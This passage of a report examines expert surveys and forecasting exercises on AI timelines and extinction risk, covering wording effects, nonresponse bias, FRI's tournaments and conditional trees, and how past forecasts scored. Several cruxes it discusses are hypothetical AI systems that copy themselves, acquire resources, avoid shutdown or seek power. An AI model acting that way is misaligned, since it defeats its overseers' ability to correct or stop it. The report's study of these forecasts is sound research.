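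| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

For HLMI in 2022, Portfolio.hu gives 2059 and Grace and colleagues give 2060.

### How do individual answers become one year?

Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve. Half of them say in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half say how likely it is within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts then fits a gamma curve, a flexible curve that rises from 0% towards 100%, to each person's points:

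$$F_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)\,\theta_i^{k_i}} \int_0^t x^{k_i-1} e^{-x/\theta_i}\,dx$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is person $i$'s probability that HLMI will be feasible within $t$ years, $k_i$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta_i$ stretches it over time, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer picks the $k_i$ and $\theta_i$ that bring the curve closest to the three points. The group's curve is the average of the $n$ individual curves:

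$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The published year is when this average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the published year is 2040, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the gamma curve can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive, because it always approaches 100%. The method of combining the curves has less effect on the 50% date. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which uses the medians of the fitted parameters, moved the date for the 2016 answers only from 2061 to 2058. But it produces a steeper curve, so it can change the early and late dates more.

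The average curve from the 2023 survey reached 10% in 2027, twenty years before it reached 50%. Grace and colleagues explain that the shaded band around the curve shows how precisely they know the average. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, so the narrowing is not evidence of growing agreement.

### How much does the wording matter?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the aggregate forecast for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents asked to name a year, while it was 34 years away among those asked for probabilities over set periods. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so the wording must have caused most of the gap. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in their 2019 survey, where asking for a year shortened forecasts by 57%. One possible reason is that people hesitate both to name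 a very distant year and to give a very high probability, but the surveys don't test this.

The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. In the latest round, the date was 2042 for HLMI, which is about every task, and 2098 for "full automation of labour", which means that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. That gap of 56 years is down from 69 in 2023 and more than a century in 2022. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Since an occupation consists largely of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, or come close.

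Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they mention two differences between the questionnaires. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents answer the question about full automation after estimating when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and after naming a job that they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a job may well lead them to give a later date for full automation.

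AI Impacts asks different people the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But two random samples from the same group of researchers should give similar dates for similar events. If the questions describe the same event, at least one of the two dates will be wrong by 28 years or more, whenever the event happens.

Most respondents probably come up with a forecast on the spot and take cues from the question. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Averaging thousands of such answers can't remove an error that the question causes. Taking the midpoint of 2042 and 2098 wouldn't help either, because nothing suggests that the errors in the two dates are equal and opposite.

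The researchers made a third estimate by asking people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a steady rate gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation in the same survey. This makes the HLMI date look more reasonable than the full automation date, though progress may not be steady and the last part may be harder than the first.

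Changes between survey rounds are more informative than any single date, because a constant wording effect can't explain a change. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI became 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. Both became earlier again in the latest round. Researchers clearly came to expect advanced AI sooner, but the surveys don't establish how much sooner.

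Researchers' expectations for specific tasks changed far less. Across the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the predicted dates moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks they moved later. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may have changed researchers' general impression of how fast AI was progressing more than their views on specific tasks.

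A different definition can also change the result. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 22% said AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. AI had also advanced since December 2024, so we can't tell how much of the difference from AI Impacts' results comes from the definition.

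### What do researchers say about extinction?

AI Impacts asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023.

A small shift in opinion could double the median. In 2023, 47% of respondents already gave an answer of 10% or more. If most people choose round numbers, few answers lie between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% when half of respondents answer 10% or more. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

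The answers also vary widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Someone who asks a few chatbots could therefore get the false impression that experts agree.

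The wording mattered less here than it did for questions about dates. One version in 2023 asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This can't be more likely than AI causing such an outcome in any way, yet 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the general question. Different people answered each version, so a gap this small could be chance. But respondents as a group didn't lower their estimates when the question left out other causes, such as deliberate misuse.

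People who rarely deal with small probabilities may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found that members of the public gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace replies that someone who meant a tiny probability would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is a good argument against the idea that the median is that far off, but some people who wrote 5% might still have settled on 1% or 2% with more thought.

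Grace accepts a different criticism, that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, so a headline that gives "the risk of extinction" as 10% is misleading.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so the answers don't divide researchers neatly into optimists and pessimists. Portfolio.hu mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Both results can be true, because someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and worry more about something that is already happening.

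Surveys are more reliable for learning what researchers want, because those answers don't depend on anyone's ability to forecast. The share of respondents who think society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. In 2024, 34% said faster progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 34% said slower progress would. Grace makes a similar argument for the extinction question. People used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the responses show that this is false even if the percentages are poor forecasts.

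### Who is missing?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 and about 90% of those it contacted in 2024 didn't take part. Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more willing to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may instead overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

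Grace replies to the critics that only about 15% of people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. If the questions about extinction had put many people off, more should have quit when they saw them. This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined because of strong views on the subject, and their median answer was also 5%.

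AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't responded to its 2023 survey. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the field. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so better representation of this group would have made the results more alarming.

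These checks can't rule out that the more worried people within each group were more likely to answer. But such a bias would have to be very strong to overturn the main result. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 51% in the latest round would correspond to about 34% of all researchers invited, still a large minority. As a better test, Grace suggests offering some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers.

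Even if everyone invited had responded, the survey would have missed people who were never on the list. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey team thinks the latest round probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people who didn't respond were less likely to work in academia and had higher h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it.

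These missing researchers may know most about what the next systems can do. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers more often saw a clear path to automated AI research than academics did, so including more of them might make the forecast date for HLMI earlier. Company researchers may also be more inclined to believe in their employers' plans. AI Impacts found in 2023 that the median extinction estimate was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents. But its industry respondents had all published recently, so they can't represent colleagues who aren't allowed to publish.

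### What happens when researchers ask different experts?

The word "expert" can cover groups with very different views. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports 33% among AI practitioners on a comparable question. In both studies the public was less favourable than the specialists, so that ranking seems more reliable than the percentages.

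Self-selection can have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before it began, their median answer to a slightly reworded version of AI Impacts' extinction question was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The rewording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who aren't worried about AI also have less reason to attend such an event.

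In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts, rather than AI researchers, about AI and world politics in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. Almost 70% thought the leading AI companies would be the most powerful non-state actors.

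Their main concerns included disruption of the labour market, democratic backsliding and companies gaining control over their regulators. The AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest round were most often concerned about false information (83%) and the manipulation of public opinion (77%). The two surveys asked different questions, so the contrast isn't a clean measure of how the two professions differ. But the choice of experts also affects which questions make sense to ask. It makes sense to ask a diplomat whether the United States and China will sign an agreement, but not a machine learning researcher.

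Some of CFR's questions also depended on technical knowledge. Asked who will be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, 46% of respondents expected only a few actors and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. Few people were in between, so an average would describe almost nobody's view. CFR thinks the split probably reflects disagreement about whether better AI will keep requiring more computing power and money, so that few can afford it, or whether technical breakthroughs will make advanced AI small and cheap. Foreign policy experts who hold either view presumably took it from people who build AI, and counting their answers can't show which view is better supported.

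## Can elicitation show why experts disagree?

Surveys can measure how much experts disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to explain the disagreement over whether AI will destroy humanity this century. FRI had people on both sides argue for months, asked them what evidence would change their minds, and calculated how much difference that evidence would make. The results count against some simple explanations, such as ignorance of the other side's arguments. They also suggest that most of the disagreement is about things nobody will observe in the next few years.

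### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who co-wrote a summary with FRI, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion about threats to humanity. FRI gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to share persuasive arguments. The experts included AI researchers from leading companies and universities, but also graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and think tank staff who study existential risk.

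Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe of any kind, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but by a smaller margin.

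Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that discussion over four months barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. Yet the two groups often agreed about AI in the near term, where researchers can eventually score the forecasts. For instance, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, a small difference compared with their eightfold gap on extinction.

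The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. They had only a couple of months to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. If he was right, people who spent more time solely on AI, with better advocates on the other side, should have come closer to agreeing.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tested whether elicitation can show why experts disagree by running an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, often with a moderator. They have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting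 at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and stood out for the quality of their reasoning. For the concerned group, the team wanted people who would probably put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well.

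The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and other material on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Most of the remaining debate took place on an online forum. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The team turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for forecasts that took about an hour each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

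| Forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments were apparently not the main reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason.

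This is fairly good evidence against Alexander's explanation, at least for these 22 people. They each spent 25 to 100 hours on a single subject and could summarise the other side's arguments well. The sceptics put in the most time and did the assigned reading on AI risk, but their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change minds more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed one of 13 such projects. When asked whether the work had shifted their own or their adversary's beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The sample left out projects that broke down, so these figures may overstate how often beliefs change. Some of the scholars also had the advantage of running new studies with their opponents,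 whereas forecasters cannot run experiments on what will happen in 2100.

### How much of the gap could events by 2030 close?

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, they should agree much more once they assume a particular event has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked participants for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of catastrophe if AI systems develop a certain ability by 2030.

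One of the strongest cruxes was whether, by 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. In the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the result would narrow that gap to 21.5 points, averaged over both possible answers, a reduction of about 5%.

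Even this question might not settle what it is meant to, because people could interpret "avoid shutdown" differently. An AI system could do it by renting servers from several cloud companies and restarting copies of itself, or by breaking into well-protected data centres, which is much harder. Two people could agree on what a system had done but disagree about whether it had avoided shutdown.

The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were whether lethal technologies would develop and whether AI systems would be caught seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that resolves one group's main doubt may therefore do little to resolve the other's. Popular subjects of debate, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were weak cruxes for both groups.

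Each group also found it highly informative whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence than simply defer to their friends.

### Do they agree about the long run?

The groups' forecasts were much closer for longer periods. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

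Concerned participants and sceptics differed most on timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

The two groups gave similar thousand-year forecasts, but the question both extended the deadline and widened the list of outcomes, so we can't tell which change brought them together. The sceptics may have been thinking of low well-being and the concerned group of extinction. Relaxing the definition without extending the deadline did little to bring the forecasts together. When asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics gave a median of 1% and the concerned group 32%.

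Some sceptics thought the remaining gap mattered less than it appeared to. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". That may be right for precautions that require little sacrifice. But before giving up a large part of the benefits of AI, a government would presumably want to know which number is closer to the truth.

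### Conditional trees

A conditional tree links a distant outcome to earlier events that would change its probability. It can help find useful cruxes without weeks of debate. For McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Conditional Trees* (2024), FRI researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about extinction from AI by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

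Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that would greatly raise this probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030. The interviewee picked the best one, described it in more detail, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They repeated this for two later dates, originally 2050 and 2070, to build a path of increasingly strong warnings. Interviewees who expected advanced AI soon could choose earlier dates.

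The answers were often too vague to forecast, so FRI staff rewrote them. One expert imagined AI depriving many people of control over their lives, for example by blacklisting them. The rewritten question set thresholds, such as AI systems keeping at least 1% of a country's people from their money for a year, or at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A question with thresholds can be settled, but it may lose part of the original idea. The expert had also specified that society would respond badly, and the rewritten question left that out.

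To see how a warning sign changes a forecast, suppose an expert gives an outcome a 10% chance. A warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. The expert would raise the forecast to 30% if the sign appeared and lower it to 5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent because the two later forecasts, weighted by their chances, average out to the current one:

$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 10\%$$

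If the expert had said 60% instead of 30%, the sign alone would have contributed 12 percentage points to a total of 10, which is impossible. The forecasters in the study often gave inconsistent answers like this at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise.

### Measuring the value of a question

Value of information is a measure of how much the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast on another. McCaslin and colleagues calculate it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. If a forecast moves from $p$ to $q$, the divergence is:

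$$K(q) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The value of information (VOI) is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,K(q_1) + \bigl(1-P(c)\bigr)\,K(q_0)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the chance that the sign appears, $q_1$ is the forecast if it does, and $q_0$ is the forecast if it doesn't. In the example, $K$ is 0.1537 for the rise to 30% and 0.0167 for the fall to 5%. The VOI is 0.2 × 0.1537 + 0.8 × 0.0167 = 0.0441.

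This number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers divide it by the highest value any question could have. That is the value of learning for certain whether the outcome will happen:

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For a forecast of 10%, the maximum is 0.3251, so the sign in the example achieves 13.6% of the maximum. A much more alarming sign that would raise the forecast to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing, would achieve about 5.5% of the maximum. Signs that are reasonably likely to appear therefore tend to score higher on this measure than dramatic but improbable ones.

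A high score measures how much people expect to learn, given what they already believe. It doesn't mean that the forecasts behind it are correct, and nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts about distant events are.

### Are the interview questions better?

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters, who had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each. McCaslin and colleagues also checked separately for questions that might interest concerned experts, then had the superforecasters rate a smaller set more carefully. They compared 13 interview questions with ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

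Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among questions with later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative in this sample, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The comparison somewhat favored the interview questions. As the researchers point out, people on forecasting platforms pick questions they find interesting or important in themselves, not questions that signal extinction. Most of the interview questions had also passed a filter based partly on scores from the same eight people who did the final rating, while the platform questions were selected only for popularity.

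With so few forecasters, one person can also change the result. The best interview question for 2030, about AI locking people out of money and voting, averaged 3.55% of the maximum value, but one forecaster's answers gave it 25%. This person thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening, but would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Without those answers, the question would average about 0.5%, and the average for all the interview questions due by 2030 would fall from 1.2% to about 0.8%. That would still be well above the average for the platform questions, though less than nine times as high.

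Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the questions, with four to six of them answering each one. The table shows how many times higher or lower their average forecast of extinction would be if the event happened. A number below 1 means the group would become less worried.

| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, voting or housing by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
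| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power by 2050 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The 13.4 comes almost entirely from the same forecaster, since the others would on average hardly have changed their forecasts. The last row is more revealing because it describes news that would push the two groups further apart. If there were still no AI system in 2070 that was both generally capable and aligned, the superforecasters would worry less, perhaps because they would conclude that no generally capable AI existed. The experts would worry more, presumably because they would expect powerful AI to exist by then and to be misaligned.

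The samples are small, so the pattern could still be noise. Within each group, no difference in value between individual questions was statistically significant.

### Putting the premises in a model

Just as SaferAI split cyberattacks into steps, researchers can split an argument about AI risk into premises and compare the probabilities that experts give each one. Suppose that catastrophe requires AI to surpass people by 2100, to develop dangerous goals, and to overcome society's defences. The probabilities below for the first premise are close to the medians in the adversarial collaboration, and the rest are invented.

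| Premise | Sceptic | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| It develops dangerous goals | 5% | 50% |
| Society fails to stop it | 3% | 50% |
| Catastrophe (product) | 0.14% | 22% |

Changing one premise at a time shows where the disagreement comes from. If the sceptic accepted the other person's view of when AI will surpass people, the sceptic's estimate would hardly change. Accepting the 50% chance of dangerous goals would raise it to 1.4%, and accepting the 50% chance that society fails would raise it to 2.3%. Both are far below the other person's 22%, so two people could agree on one premise and still give very different estimates.

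Seth Baum and colleagues used this approach on a dispute about superintelligent AI between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project built a much larger model, which links the main hypotheses in the debate to several ways that AI could go wrong. Its developers wanted to check that experts mean the same thing by a term before asking them for probabilities. They designed an exercise in which experts group cards labeled with terms, such as those used in AI safety, and explain their choices. When they described the exercise, they had tried it only among themselves.

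People can examine a model now instead of waiting until 2030, but someone has to choose its structure, and experts may disagree about that too. The sceptics in FRI's study tended to doubt that arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting at all, so they might reject the whole model even if the researchers entered the sceptics' own probabilities correctly.

### Facts, world views or selection?

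Facts that will be known by 2030 seem to explain little of the disagreement, but the evidence covers only the cruxes that participants thought of and had time to rate. Facts that will take longer to establish probably matter much more. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about how long it will take AI to far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These are all factual questions, though nobody can answer them yet.

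The researchers also found differences in world view. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one, humans, arrived. Both observations are true, but the groups disagree about which is the better guide to AI.

Different starting probabilities can keep people disagreeing even when they are reasonable and well informed. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same probabilities, and know each other's current probabilities, can't continue to disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that assuming identical starting points is problematic in practice. Suppose two people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.12% and 20%, and both accept a piece of evidence that is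 ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming. Their forecasts should rise to about 1.2% and 71%. To get from 0.12% to 20%, the sceptic would need evidence that is roughly 200 times likelier if a catastrophe is coming.

Part of the gap may come from how people assign probabilities to things they don't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others that you can't see. You could answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are of rolling a star, and 4/6 if asked whether one could come up. In the same way, someone who counts only demonstrated dangers would give a lower probability of catastrophe than someone who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out. FRI's studies didn't test this explanation, but it fits the sceptics' preference for real-world demonstrations over theory.

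"World view" is a convenient label for any disagreement the other explanations don't account for, so the first step is to rule out selection effects. FRI chose the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration because they disagreed, so the 20-point gap between them doesn't show how far apart AI experts and forecasters are in general. The experts interviewed for the conditional trees were recommended by FRI's funders and contacts. Of those 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10%, while the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put it at 3%.

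The way participants were selected makes it harder to identify why they disagreed, though it can't explain why they failed to persuade one another. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts. They may have disagreed because of their training, their forecasting skill, or the beliefs that drew some of them to AI safety. Several concerned participants also had good forecasting records, which makes a simple difference in skill less likely. Pairing concerned superforecasters with sceptical AI researchers would be a better test, because it would reverse the link between profession and opinion.

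## How accurate have elicited forecasts about AI been?

Some shorter-term forecasts about AI can now be checked, though nobody will know for decades whether FRI's sceptics or its concerned participants were right about extinction. Since 2022, most groups have underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

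### Which forecasts can we score?

To score a forecast, you need a date and a resolution rule, which says in advance how to decide what happened. A forecast that AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 has both. A forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2050 has a date, but it is far off, and even then people may disagree about whether machines can do every task.

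FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, avoids some of these disputes by having the panel itself judge the outcome. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the paper first described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate could also expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), FRI reworded the paper after critics pointed this out.

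Checking forecasts before their date also creates a bias. Suppose you predict that the best AI system will score 40% on a benchmark at the end of 2030. If a system scores 50% next year, your forecast was clearly too low, but if scores stall at 20%, nobody can call it too high until the end of 2030. People who check unfinished forecasts will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters make both equally often. Waiting for a fixed date and then scoring every question is fairer.

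Even a fair test of short-range forecasts reveals little about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050. People can also predict earlier dates for particular tasks without predicting an earlier date for HLMI. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of researchers, the predicted date for an AI-written bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. The 49 people who answered both surveys moved their combined HLMI forecast later, from 2062 to 2076, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

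### What happened to the tournament's forecasts?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2022 persuasion tournament had resolved. They included questions about AI scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table, based on FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave these outcomes.

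| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecast was better than the superforecasters', but neither was good. The experts gave the event an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. It happened, so their Brier scores were 0.84 and 0.95, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

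The errors on the four outcomes are probably correlated. If we treat the outcomes as a single surprise, they are only two to four times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, the ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

The olympiad question also had the timing problem. Participants predicted the year AI would first win a gold medal, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won one by then. Otherwise, it would still be open and nobody would have counted it.

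The tournament's climate questions suggest another explanation for the experts' advantage on AI. Experts may be more optimistic about their own subjects. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger. In both fields, experts expected technology to improve faster than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

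### How has the newer panel done?

In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was probably "substantially underestimating" AI progress.

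A reader pointed out in the comments that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a modest improvement can raise the score a lot. The experts' forecast was still much too low, but this result alone is weaker evidence about the pace of AI than it appears from the percentages.

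The panel did somewhat better on METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. When FRI asked in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and fell less than 25 minutes short of the other two with more than seven months left, so the experts' forecast will probably turn out too low.

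Forecasters can also underestimate because of the information they receive. LEAP's organisers told panelists that AI assisted with 2% of US work hours. A later version of the research behind that figure put the share for November 2024 at 4.1%, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Most panelists expected the share to double to about 4% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. If 4.1% was the right starting point, the share rose by only about 40%, so panelists may have overestimated how quickly people would adopt AI, even though their forecasts seem too low.

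### A survey that came closer

The best evidence against the idea that everyone underestimates AI comes from an online survey of 421 people. At the start of 2025, they made forecasts for the end of the year, so all the questions could be scored at the same time. The results below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model where it had set a record.

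| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
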